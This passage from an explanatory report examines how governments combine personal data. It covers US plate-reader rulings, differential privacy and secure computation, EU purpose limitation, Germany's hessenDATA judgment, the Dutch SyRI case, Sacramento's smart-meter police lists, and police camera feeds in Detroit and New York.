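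If a plate-reader network is also an all-encompassing database, then by the same reasoning obtaining even four photographs from it is a search. Trial courts have mostly decided that it is not such a database, and they still consider how much the police obtained. *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Kerr, Reason, 2026) describes the first such ruling after Chatrie. The Riley court found that eight photographs, even combined with other information, could not show the suspect's complete routes.

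The police had much less reason for their search in Kyle. A deputy in Tulsa County noticed a California plate and queried two plate-reader databases, one of them run by the company Flock. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, reports that the deputy then stopped the driver, questioned her about her travels and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Hill excluded the evidence. She accepted that plate readers are less revealing than phones, and they do record fewer locations. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, compared with 101 a day in Carpenter and an average of 720 a day in the type of data at issue in Chatrie. She considered it decisive that the police could passively record everyone's movements for weeks and consult them for any purpose.

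MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, caution that a shorter history, or one from a single city, might have led to a different result. They add that nearly every earlier court had ruled the other way. In November, Alabama judge Bill Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis held that the cameras give only snapshots of cars that happen to pass them, and that a court "must rule on the facts as they are", not on what the network might become.

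The Norfolk court reasoned similarly. It accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but held that the point was "not today" because the cameras did not blanket the city. Oddly, this implies that Norfolk could make its network unconstitutional by buying more cameras, and nobody could tell the police chief in advance which purchase would do it.

*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argues that recent cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. That seems premature, given Riley, the Alabama ruling and an October decision in which a California trial court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's searches. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) reports the dismissal, a defeat for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the campaign group representing the plaintiffs.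 Higher courts may soon settle more of the question. Plate-reader appeals are pending in the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits and, according to *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026), in the Sixth. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard arguments in another case in July.

Legislators could avoid the counting problem by regulating the type of query. *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (Wheeler, 2026) proposes that state laws require warrants for searches of where a car has been, but not for live alerts, such as one telling police that a stolen car has just passed a camera. Wheeler was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in Norfolk, but he works mainly with police departments and favours the cameras. He considers the evidence that they reduce crime weak, but thinks that a camera, at under $3,000, pays for itself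 by helping to solve a handful of cases. He does not expect warrants to slow investigations seriously. His rule is clear enough for an officer to follow, though it would have required a warrant even for the eight photographs in the Riley kidnapping cases.

### Keeping the statistics and losing the histories

A transport planner doesn't need anyone's travel history to know how many people cross a river each morning. Engineers have developed several ways to answer such questions without exposing individuals.

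The simplest protection is to coarsen the data. *YJMob100K*, a set of traces from 100,000 phone users in a Japanese city, rounds each position to a 500 m by 500 m square and each time to half an hour, and hides the dates and the city's name. But de Montjoye and colleagues singled out 95 percent of people in data about as coarse as this, with urban antennas that covered as little as 0.15 square kilometres each. The protection therefore depends heavily on hiding the dates and the city.

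Publishing only counts, such as the number of phones in each square every half hour, is safer, but counts can still reveal information about individuals. In *Trajectory Recovery from Ash*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017) reconstructed individual paths from such counts with an accuracy of 73 to 91 percent. Their method relied on people staying put at night, moving short distances between counts, and repeating their routines. Subtracting one count from another can also reveal personal information. If a city reports seven benefit claimants in a building, and six after one tenant moves out and nothing else has changed, the tenant was a claimant.

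Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's records, and let M be a procedure that answers questions with some random noise added. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

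Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy requires an answer to be almost as likely without a person's records as with them. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, because e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio, in Bayes' rule, that an answer can supply about any one person.

For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one person can change the count. Suppose a city publishes how many cardholders used a station between 8 and 9 one morning, with ε set to 0.5. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the scale is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is 2√2, or about 2.8. A true count of 1,000 might be published as 1,003, which is accurate enough for planning trains. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that a neighbour was at the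 station could raise that estimate to at most 62 percent after seeing the published count, because e^0.5 is about 1.65 and 1.65/2.65 is 0.62.

The protection weakens as the city answers more questions, because the values of ε add up. After ten such counts that could each include the neighbour, the total is 5 and the ceiling rises from 62 to 99.3 percent. To keep the total at 0.5, the city would have to give each count an ε of 0.05, which raises the standard deviation to 28. A busy station's count can tolerate that much noise, but it would make the count for a bus stop with six passengers useless. Differential privacy also does not hide general patterns. If the counts show that nearly everyone on a street leaves for work before dawn, an observer can guess that a particular resident does too.

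With ordinary differential privacy, somebody still has to hold the raw data in one place. Secure multi-party computation lets agencies calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose the housing, health and police departments want to know the total number of emergency visits they made to a district, but none will reveal its own figure. Each splits its number into three random shares whose sum has the same last three digits as that number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other departments.

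| Department and its secret figure | Share for housing | Share for health | Share for police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing: 120 | 700 | 250 | 170 |
| Health: 45 | 310 | 600 | 135 |
| Police: 30 | 80 | 415 | 535 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 90 | 265 | 840 |

Each department adds up the shares it holds and publishes the last three digits. The published numbers add up to 1,195, and the last three digits, 195, are the true total. More elaborate versions can also multiply and compare numbers, and count the people who appear in two registers. In Boston, the Women's Workforce Council has used secure computation to compare men's and women's pay across employers that would not disclose their payrolls.

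The method hides each agency's figures during the calculation, but the total can still reveal them. If the housing and health agencies share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 195 and learn that the police made 30 visits. Agencies can reduce this risk by adding differentially private noise to the total before they publish it.

These techniques suit statistics because a total hardly depends on any one person. A decision about a named person has to depend on that person's records, which differential privacy prevents. Suppose an office wants to know whether a particular tenant is on a list of people with unpaid fines. With ε at 0.5, the best procedure gives the correct answer only 62 percent of the time, far too unreliable to act on. To be right 99 percent of the time, ε would have to be about 4.6, and the answer would then reveal almost everything the noise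 was meant to hide.

Secure computation can produce an exact answer about a named person. For example, it could calculate a tenant's risk score from five departments' records without any department seeing the others' files, so fewer officials could browse them. But the office that receives the score learns something about the tenant that no department knew before, so the aggregation argument applies fully to the score. Mistakes may also be harder for the tenant to correct, because no official has seen the records side by side.

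## Using data for a purpose it was not collected for

The purpose limitation rule in European law already requires an organisation that collected data for one purpose to have a separate justification before using it for another. The aggregation argument supports requiring this kind of justification.

Purpose limitation is different from secrecy, security and consent, though people often confuse them. If a parking clerk sends a driver's payment history to the city's benefits office over an encrypted connection, the data stays secret and secure, but the city has still put it to a new use. The rule also covers data collected without consent, so it restricts what a tax office can do with the returns people must file. Either consent or a statute can justify a new use. Even ordinary data can be put to new uses, as when police in Sacramento used electricity readings to look for cannabis growers.

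### The European rule and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. An organisation can therefore use the data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist. A water company could probably use meter readings to look for leaks, but it almost certainly could not sell them to an alarm company to show which houses are empty.

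Statistics, research and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. Legislatures can also authorise an incompatible use for objectives such as public security, prosecuting crime, taxation, public health and social security. These objectives cover most of what a city might want to do with combined data, so the main constraint is that the authorising law must be necessary and proportionate. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which lets police reuse data for another policing purpose on similar conditions.

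### The German judgment of 2023

Germany's highest court has set out in unusual detail what a law allowing such reuse must contain. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's analysis platform, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. In 2018 it passed a law to authorise the platform. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had not used it when the court ruled.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes hessenDATA, a platform that automatically copied three police databases, including the one in which officers recorded every case they handled. It also used telephone records and the contents of seized phones. At the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those cases they aimed to prevent future crimes, and in the other 2,000 they aimed to avert a danger.

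The case files covered witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had documented some connection with them. That definition counts even someone who only reported a crime as involved.

The court began with purpose limitation. Police may reuse data for its original purpose if the same authority uses it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as life or property. They can then treat it as a lead without showing the degree of danger or suspicion that they needed to collect it. For example, detectives who lawfully obtained phone records while investigating one drug ring could generally consult them when investigating another. But police may reuse data from bugged homes and hacked computers only if there is a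 new danger serious enough to justify it.

Any new use of the data has to pass what the court calls the test of hypothetical recollection. Authorities may reuse data from intrusive surveillance only if the constitution would allow them to collect the same data again, by equally intrusive means, for the new purpose. The new crime or danger must therefore be about as serious as the one that justified the original collection. Police might reuse a wiretap from a murder inquiry to stop a kidnapping, but not to catch a shoplifter. The data must also provide a specific basis for further investigation, though the evidence need not be as strong as it was for the original surveillance.

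Using data that another authority collected always counts as a change of purpose. This applies to most systems in which cities combine data, because they draw on several agencies.

Hesse could not easily have applied these rules, because its software would have needed a label on each item showing why the police had collected it. Everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling the data. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that the state's law might exempt the platform from purpose limitation altogether. The court struck down both laws for a different reason. It did not decide whether either complied with purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued the point adequately.

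The court reasoned that automated analysis is an intrusion of its own, in addition to the original collection. It accepted that police have always pieced together information from different sources. But purpose limitation developed when people did this by hand and could process only a limited amount. Software removes that limit and can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have compiled. Purpose limitation alone may therefore offer too little protection, even if the police follow it fully.

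### How the limits tighten

Under the court's ruling, the requirements become stricter as the data become broader and the methods more powerful. The court did not set a number of records at which analysis becomes an intrusion.

| What the statute permits | What the analysis must protect | When police may run it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed profiles, or broad searches for patterns in people's data | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, liberty or national security | When there is an identifiable danger |
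| Less intrusive analysis, with limited data and methods | Interests of considerable weight, such as preventing fairly serious crimes | When there is an identifiable danger |
| The same less intrusive analysis | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly earlier |
| Analysis that reveals no more than slow manual work could, or that concerns only places | Whatever purpose limitation allows | Whenever purpose limitation allows |

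A danger is identifiable when specific facts suggest what kind of incident may happen in the foreseeable future and which people may be involved. General experience, such as that burglaries rise in winter, is not enough.

An analysis is more intrusive if it includes data on bystanders, other agencies' records or biometric data, if it looks for statistical oddities without starting from a known fact, or if software rates how dangerous a person is. A legislature can reduce the intrusion by requiring officers to add files by hand, limiting who has access or setting deadlines for deletion. The court also gave some weight to the fact that a search passes over most people in seconds and has no consequences for them. If a legislature wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

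This approach spares police officers the counting problem that troubles American courts, but legislators still have to decide how much data is too much.

The court also judged the laws by what they permitted, whereas the Alabama judge in the plate-reader case refused to rule on what a network might become. Hesse explained that its police used the analysis only after a suspected crime, and only when they expected similar crimes to follow. The court replied that this practice was narrower than the law required, but still did not depend on an identifiable danger. The offences police could cite also included preparatory acts, which may be far from any actual harm.

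Hamburg's provision was therefore void. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest because the power might be important to police work there, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). In the meantime, officers had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, informants and similarly intrusive sources. The judgment did not affect the separate power to analyse data to avert a danger.

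### German law since the judgment

The ruling has not stopped such platforms from spreading. It may have helped them spread, because legislatures now know roughly what a law has to contain. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new laws and bills at state and federal level.

Hesse amended its law in 2023. The campaign group GFF, which had supported the original complaints, filed another in June 2024, arguing that the new version leaves the police to set essential rules. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, makes a similar criticism in a paper on the revised law, saying it is unclear which data the police may process, what methods they may use, and what kinds of results they may produce. GFF also filed a complaint against Bavaria in July 2025. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the Bavarian police had used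 their Palantir-based platform for at least a year without a legal basis. Both cases are still pending.

North Rhine-Westphalia extensively amended its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that GFF filed in 2022. The decision leaves open whether the amended law is constitutional, and the state's data protection commissioner doubts that it is. The news site netzpolitik.org, in its collection *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, also reports that Saxony has passed a new police law and that the Left and the Greens have asked Berlin's constitutional court to review Berlin's police law. In Baden-Württemberg, Green party members voted overwhelmingly to cancel the state's Palantir contract, but the state government kept it. Much of the political dispute is about the American supplier, although purpose limitation would apply equally to German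 software.

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and criminal investigators. In one of its bills before the Bundestag, it calls automated analysis a central means of handling the growing volume of data in investigations. The detectives' union, the BDK, supports the police bills. Its paper *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (2026) argues that serious criminals now organise digitally and across borders, in ways that traditional methods increasingly miss.

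The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a separate bill on criminal procedure, would let investigators analyse data across unrelated cases. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that its thresholds are too low and that investigators would not need a judge's order. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports that expert opinion at a hearing on 21 September 2026 ranged from approval to complete rejection. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, focuses on the experts who thought the bills unconstitutional. The powers were still only planned on 20 October, when the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) reported the government's answer to questions about them.

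Legal scholars disagree more about how legislatures have responded to the 2023 judgment than about the judgment itself. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures do so little to reduce the intrusion in the simplest way, by including less data. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that creating a permanent pool is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs an analysis, because the pool includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. He considers the lack of time limits and minimum conditions for storing data in the pool enough to make the current laws unconstitutional. If the court agrees, strict rules on who may search a platform will not be enough to make it lawful.

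The EU's AI Act may impose further limits. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk systems under the Act. But the EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch government built a system called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, to look for benefit fraud in data about whole neighbourhoods. Under rules from 2014, municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and labour inspectors could ask for a SyRI project. They could link 17 categories of records, including people's work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. The agencies chose the area, such as two districts in the south of Rotterdam.

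A separate body replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model flagged and sent their data to analysts at the social affairs ministry. If the analysts agreed that someone deserved investigation, the ministry issued a risk report. The agencies could use a report to open an inquiry, but it did not itself stop anyone's benefits.

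In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check how the model worked, or whether it treated people unfairly because they were poor or had a migrant background. The law did not require the authorities to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data, and nobody independent reviewed a project before it began. The court also thought the law let the authorities link too much data with too few safeguards to satisfy purpose limitation.

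The German court was mainly concerned with the grounds for an analysis, and the Dutch court with whether anyone could check it. Publishing the risk model would have answered much of the Dutch court's criticism, but it would not have given the authorities a specific reason to examine each household. In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud.

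The government did not appeal, but Dutch agencies have continued to combine data under other laws. In 2024 parliament adopted the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect in 2025. It covers four kinds of partnership, dealing with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime and people with several serious problems at once. The last kind brings together police, councils and care providers. The act specifies the partnerships' purposes and requires staff to check the results of automated analysis before passing them on.

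Supporters argued that agencies were already sharing data under a patchwork of agreements and needed a clear legal basis. Opponents called the bill "Super SyRI", and the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised the Senate to reject it in 2021. The act provides more oversight than SyRI had, but it also makes sharing routine where it once required a separate project. The limits on sharing therefore depend heavily on how strictly the partnerships interpret their purposes.

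### The case for joining data up

Purpose limitation also has drawbacks. If agencies can't share data, people have to supply the same facts repeatedly, and some give up before they get the help they are due. In a US experiment, Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) had a tax-preparation company copy low-income families' tax details into the application form for college aid and help them complete it. The share of high-school seniors who went on to complete two years of college rose from 28 to 36 percent. Because the families also received personal help, reusing the data may account for only part of the gain.

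Purpose limitation need not prevent such schemes. The American families chose to take part, and a statute can authorize reuse on a larger scale. Since the early 1990s, Belgium's social security agencies have obtained facts from one another through an exchange called the Crossroads Bank instead of asking citizens again. Each agency keeps the data it collected, and an independent committee generally has to approve exchanges. This takes more administrative work than one large database, but an agency receives only the facts it needs for an approved purpose.

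For emergencies, the best evidence concerns a very simple data link. Athey and Stern (2002), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Emergency Health Care Outcomes*, studied Pennsylvania counties as they adopted a system that matched an emergency caller's telephone number to an address. Patients were in better condition when ambulances arrived, and fewer died. The system looked up only the address of a person who had called for help, so its success is weak evidence about the value of pooling police, health and benefit records.

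Mobile phones can now send the caller's position automatically, but an agency may still lack legal authority to use it. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) is a bill that would provide that authority and also let the police combine their databases. Few callers would object to an ambulance crew knowing where they are, but the combined police databases would include people who never asked for help.

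Inquiries into deaths provide the strongest argument for sharing data, though they often blame poor practice more than the law. Hesse's government justified its 2018 law partly by citing the murders of the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people between 2000 and 2007 while authorities failed to share information. But parliamentary investigators also found that detectives had long looked for the killers among criminals and the victims' families. A joint database would not have corrected that prejudice and might have given detectives more records to support the wrong theory.

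In Britain, officials and companies have wrongly blamed data protection law for failures to keep or share information. Ian Huntley got a job as a school caretaker although police had received several allegations of sexual offences against him, and in 2002 he murdered two girls in Soham. The police force that had handled the allegations at first blamed the Data Protection Act for its lack of records. Sir Michael Bichard's inquiry found serious failings in the force's record-keeping and recommended clearer guidance on retaining and sharing records. In 2003 an elderly London couple died at home after British Gas had cut off their supply. The company said the act had prevented it from alerting social services, but the Information Commissioner disagreed.

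People can die when officials misunderstand a rule about sharing data. Officials are understandably cautious, because they may face a complaint if they share too much but may never learn what happened if they share too little. Clear permission to pass on a specific fact in a specific kind of emergency would address this without giving everyone access to everything.

In other cases, purpose limitation prevents useful work. The German court accepted that automated analysis could produce intelligence that milder methods could not produce equally well. A ban on searching everyone's records for suspicious patterns will therefore sometimes leave a danger undetected. How often this happens is unknown, because the figure of 14,000 cases a year measures how much the police used hessenDATA, not how many crimes they prevented with it.

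### Three uses for parking payments

Suppose a city's parking app records each car's number plate, the street, and when the driver starts and stops paying. The city collects this data to charge drivers and enforce parking rules. The German court designed its re-collection test for data from intrusive police surveillance, so the test applies to parking payments only by analogy, but it still separates reasonable new uses from unreasonable ones.

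Street planners want to know when parking spaces are full. The city could lawfully collect this information by sending someone to count cars, so reusing existing data for this purpose is easy to justify. EU law also treats statistics as compatible with the original purpose. The analysis concerns places, not people, which puts it in the least demanding category of the German scale. Planners can work with a table showing, for example, that 38 of a street's 40 spaces are taken at 6 p.m. They don't need number plates, so the city should remove them before sharing the data.

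Next, detectives want to know who paid to park on one street between 2 and 4 p.m. on the day of a burglary. The request comes from a different authority and has a different purpose, but a crime has occurred, the request covers only one street for two hours, and police on the street could lawfully have noted the same plates. The request would probably pass. The records could help even if the burglar didn't pay for parking, because a driver who did may have seen something.

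The answer changes if the police want to load every parking payment into an analysis platform and look for drivers who behave like burglars. The data would cover thousands of people with no connection to any crime, and the software would rate each of them individually. Such an analysis would be permitted only if there were an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. Ordinary burglary threatens property, which does not normally qualify, so the proposal would not be permitted even if the software worked well.

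Finally, the benefits office wants to score households for fraud. If a claimant says she lives alone, but the same visitor pays to park on her street most nights, the software raises her score. The office could not plausibly justify collecting a year of everyone's parking locations for this purpose, because it has no specific reason to suspect most of those people. The analysis would also reveal relationships, which the court considered especially intrusive. Preventing benefit fraud is also not a particularly weighty interest in the court's sense.

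Errors would make it worse. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claimant households are committing fraud, and that the software flags 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 120 fraudulent households and 490 honest ones, so about four in five of the flagged households would have done nothing wrong. In those cases, the visitor might be a night carer or a neighbour's boyfriend.

If the office had already received credible evidence about one claimant, it could make a better case for asking about one car on one street over a few weeks. It would still have to show that the inquiry was proportionate to the money at stake and that a simpler step, such as asking her about the car, would not be enough.

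## Whether residents can consent to combined data

A city that wants to use its parking payment data for a new purpose could ask the drivers for permission. Consent is the most familiar justification for using personal data, and public bodies sometimes claim to have it when nobody remembers giving it.

### Four conditions

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be informed (the person knows what the organisation will do with the data), freely given (they can refuse without serious loss) and specific (they agree to a particular use). They must also be able to withdraw consent at any time and stop that use. American law is less uniform, but these are sensible tests anywhere. The table applies them to three common sources of city data.

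| | Street camera | Transit card | Smart meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A sign shows that a camera is there, but not what police compare the video with | Passengers expect a record of fares, but perhaps not years of stored journeys | Customers see a monthly total and may not know about hourly readings |
| Real alternative | Another route, if one has no cameras | Cash, if the operator takes it | An older type of meter, often for a fee |
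| Specific use | Walking past a camera expresses no agreement | Buying a card suggests agreement to fare collection | Opening an account suggests agreement to billing |
| Withdrawal | Almost impossible, since the operator rarely knows who is in the video | Stopping use of the card leaves old journeys on file | Changing the meter leaves old readings on file |

The street camera fails every test of consent. The transit card does best, provided that cash fares cost the same as card fares, but it loses this advantage when the operator shares the data. Once participants in Melbourne's data competition had copies, a passenger could not withdraw three years of journey records by throwing away the card.

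Combining data makes the first condition much harder to meet. Five sources can be combined in 26 ways, counting every pair and every larger group, and the data from New York's 19 agencies can be combined in more than half a million. Most of those combinations are pointless, and a form could describe the few that matter, but it can't describe a combination that nobody has thought of yet. The city would have to ask again for each new combination, which is practical for users of a parking app but not for people who once walked past a camera.

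### Why public bodies rely on legal authority

A tax office that needed consent could tax only people who agreed to pay. Fraud investigators would have the same problem, because the people they most want to examine would refuse.

Even where people can refuse, those who depend on an agency may not feel free to. A tenant applying for emergency housing, for example, may agree to data sharing because they need the housing. The EU regulation's preamble therefore says that consent is unlikely to be valid where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as the example. Public authorities usually rely instead on a legal duty or a public task assigned to them by law.

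Citing a statute as the authority for combining data is more honest than asking residents for a signature that makes no difference. It also gives residents something to challenge, since a court can decide whether the statute permits what the agency is doing. Consent still suits optional services, such as the help with college-aid forms that American families chose to accept. In Sacramento, an electricity utility claimed both legal authority and its customers' consent, but a court rejected both claims.

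### Sacramento's electricity lists

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility with an elected board, gave its customers smart meters between 2009 and 2011. The meters record electricity use by the hour and send SMUD the readings every four hours. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a police captain arranged with SMUD in about 2014 to use electricity data to look for homes where cannabis was being grown illegally. Indoor growers typically keep young plants under lamps for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12, which leaves a pattern in the hourly readings.

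By 2023 the procedure worked like this:

1. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD, zip code by zip code, for customers using at least 2,800 kWh a month.
2. SMUD sent back their names, addresses and monthly totals.
3. The employee deleted homes outside the city and returned the list.
4. SMUD checked the remaining customers' readings for a 12- or 18-hour pattern and sent the police the ones that matched.
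5. Officers generally sent a warning letter to customers using less than 8,000 kWh, and investigated those using more.

In October 2023, about 4,800 customers were left after the third step and four after the fourth. The next three rounds ended with nine, six and nine customers. The city argued that this was a targeted inquiry because officers saw only the short lists and needed more evidence to get a search warrant.

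According to EFF, which represented the residents who sued, each round of requests meant searching the data of all 650,000 customers, and over the years SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high use. These figures don't conflict with the city's, which count the few people who came to an officer's attention through the latest version of the filter. A police employee still received the names and electricity use of thousands of others.

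High electricity use has many innocent causes. *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes two visits from county sheriff's deputies. Nguyen has a spinal cord injury, charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs heating or air conditioning almost constantly because his body can't regulate its temperature. On the first visit, he says, a deputy pushed past him without a warrant, and the search found nothing. On the second, in May 2020, two deputies told him that SMUD had reported his high use, and accused him of growing marijuana. When he refused to let them in, one put a hand over his holstered gun. SMUD first denied sharing his data, then admitted it a few days later. The deputies worked for the county, so the city's filter and warning letters would not have protected him.

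The city had serious reasons for wanting the lists. Growers often rewire houses without permits and cut holes in walls and ceilings, which helps fire spread. The city's expert cited a study suggesting that such houses were 24 times more likely to create a fire hazard. Robbers also target the houses. The city said it knew of no other effective way to find them before something went wrong.

Its evidence of success is harder to interpret, because its court filing uses 97 percent for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of cannabis investigations that began with SMUD's data. In another, it is the share of 575 search warrants based on that data, from 2018 to 2023, that led officers to illegal cannabis. If the second version is right, about 558 searches found illegal cannabis. But police obtained those warrants after further investigation, so the rate doesn't show how many people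 received a letter or a visit when they weren't growing cannabis.

### Consent by paying the bill

SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) rested mainly on legal duty. Under California law, a public utility "shall" provide customer data when police request it for an ongoing investigation. SMUD argued that it should not be the one to decide what the police may call an investigation.

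SMUD also argued that its customers had consented. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to law enforcement, its bills link to the policy, and it sends a notice every year. About 40 percent of customers had joined before the policy covered this kind of disclosure, but in SMUD's view they agreed by "continuing to use and pay for power". Anyone who objected could have an older, analog meter for a set-up fee of $145 or $147 (SMUD gave both figures) and $14 a month, or about $315 in the first year. SMUD had roughly 700 analog meters and 750,000 smart ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 was analog.

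Few customers refused, probably because most didn't know they could rather than because they didn't mind. A link on an electricity bill is easy to miss. The fee would also have bought only partial protection. An analog meter hides the daily pattern, but SMUD must still read the total to bill the customer, and the first list was based on totals. Customers could not switch to another electricity supplier, and the policy's wording covered police requests of every kind. Consent was therefore very weak on all four conditions.

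SMUD argued more convincingly that hourly readings reveal little. The readings can't identify an appliance, and a run of high use might be an electric car charging. SMUD added that the residents' expert had previously considered readings more than half an hour apart harmless. But the police wanted the pattern filter because it suggested what someone was doing inside the house.

### What the court decided

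On 20 November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that SMUD had violated section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code, which forbids public electric utilities to disclose customers' usage data without consent, with some exceptions. She held that the exception for an ongoing investigation did not apply. The police were requesting data on whole zip codes at regular intervals, without any report of a crime at a particular address. They signed a form stating that there was an ongoing investigation, but SMUD had written the form and preprinted that statement on it.

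According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the judge also rejected SMUD's other defences, including customer consent, a claim that SMUD owned the data, and a claimed First Amendment right to search it.

The residents won only part of their case. The judge rejected their claim under the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief, according to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026). She also found that a third petitioner, the Asian American Liberation Network, had no standing to sue.

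On the constitutional claim, SMUD and the city relied on a 1999 decision that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity delivered to their homes. EFF objects that the amount was never the main issue, because SMUD searched the hourly readings at the police's request and gave them its conclusions. The objection is strong, because a statement that someone's lights run for exactly 12 hours a day gives the police information that a monthly total doesn't, even if they never see the hourly readings. Since the constitutional claim failed, the customers' protection depends on a statute, which the legislature could amend.

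The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued on 8 January, ordered SMUD to stop providing zip-code lists under the investigation exception when no investigation is under way, and to report on its compliance within 60 days. Police may still ask about a particular suspect. SMUD said it would "happily comply" and was glad to be rid of a laborious task. The city had already stopped asking for lists in November 2024.

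EFF then asked for about $2.1 million in legal fees in March 2026, in a motion that does not mention an appeal. SMUD (2026) challenged some of the residents' claimed costs.

### When one person agrees for another

Data about one person often reveals something about someone else. If a building's total electricity use is public and nine of its ten households publish their own figures, anyone can find the tenth household's figure by subtraction, even though that household never agreed to share it.

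With cameras, the person who consents may hardly appear in the data. Since 2016, businesses in Detroit have been able to pay for cameras that send live video to the city's real-time crime center, a police unit that views cameras, plate readers, emergency calls and records together on one software platform. A petrol station's owner can meet all four conditions. The owner signs a contract, knows where the video goes and can leave the scheme. The customers and passers-by, who make up most of what the cameras film, have not signed anything. A flashing green light outside marks the business as a participant, but someone who needs petrol at midnight, when no other station is open, cannot easily avoid the cameras.

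Shop owners have always been free to film their premises and hand over a recording after a robbery, and few people think each customer should have a veto. A permanent live feed gives police more than a record of one robbery, because it lets them follow anyone who comes in and compare that person with other records.

In New York's public housing, the landlord and the police connected cameras to the police's citywide surveillance platform without telling the tenants. Big Apple Connect is a city programme that gives public housing residents free internet. At a council hearing, officials confirmed that police were using the programme's connections to watch housing cameras live (Groz, 2025, *NYPD Plans Massive Expansion of Real-Time Surveillance in NYCHA Housing*). The police had linked 68 cameras at one development. They planned to add 1,900 at 19 more developments by the end of 2025, and eventually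 to have 17,897 cameras at 119 developments.

The city's technology office admitted it had never told residents. Biometric Update's *NYPD turns public housing Internet program into surveillance network* reports that, before the hearing, the housing authority had said the programme was not intended to support its cameras, and the technology office had said there were no live feeds. Police later confirmed officers could watch live video and play back up to 30 days of it.

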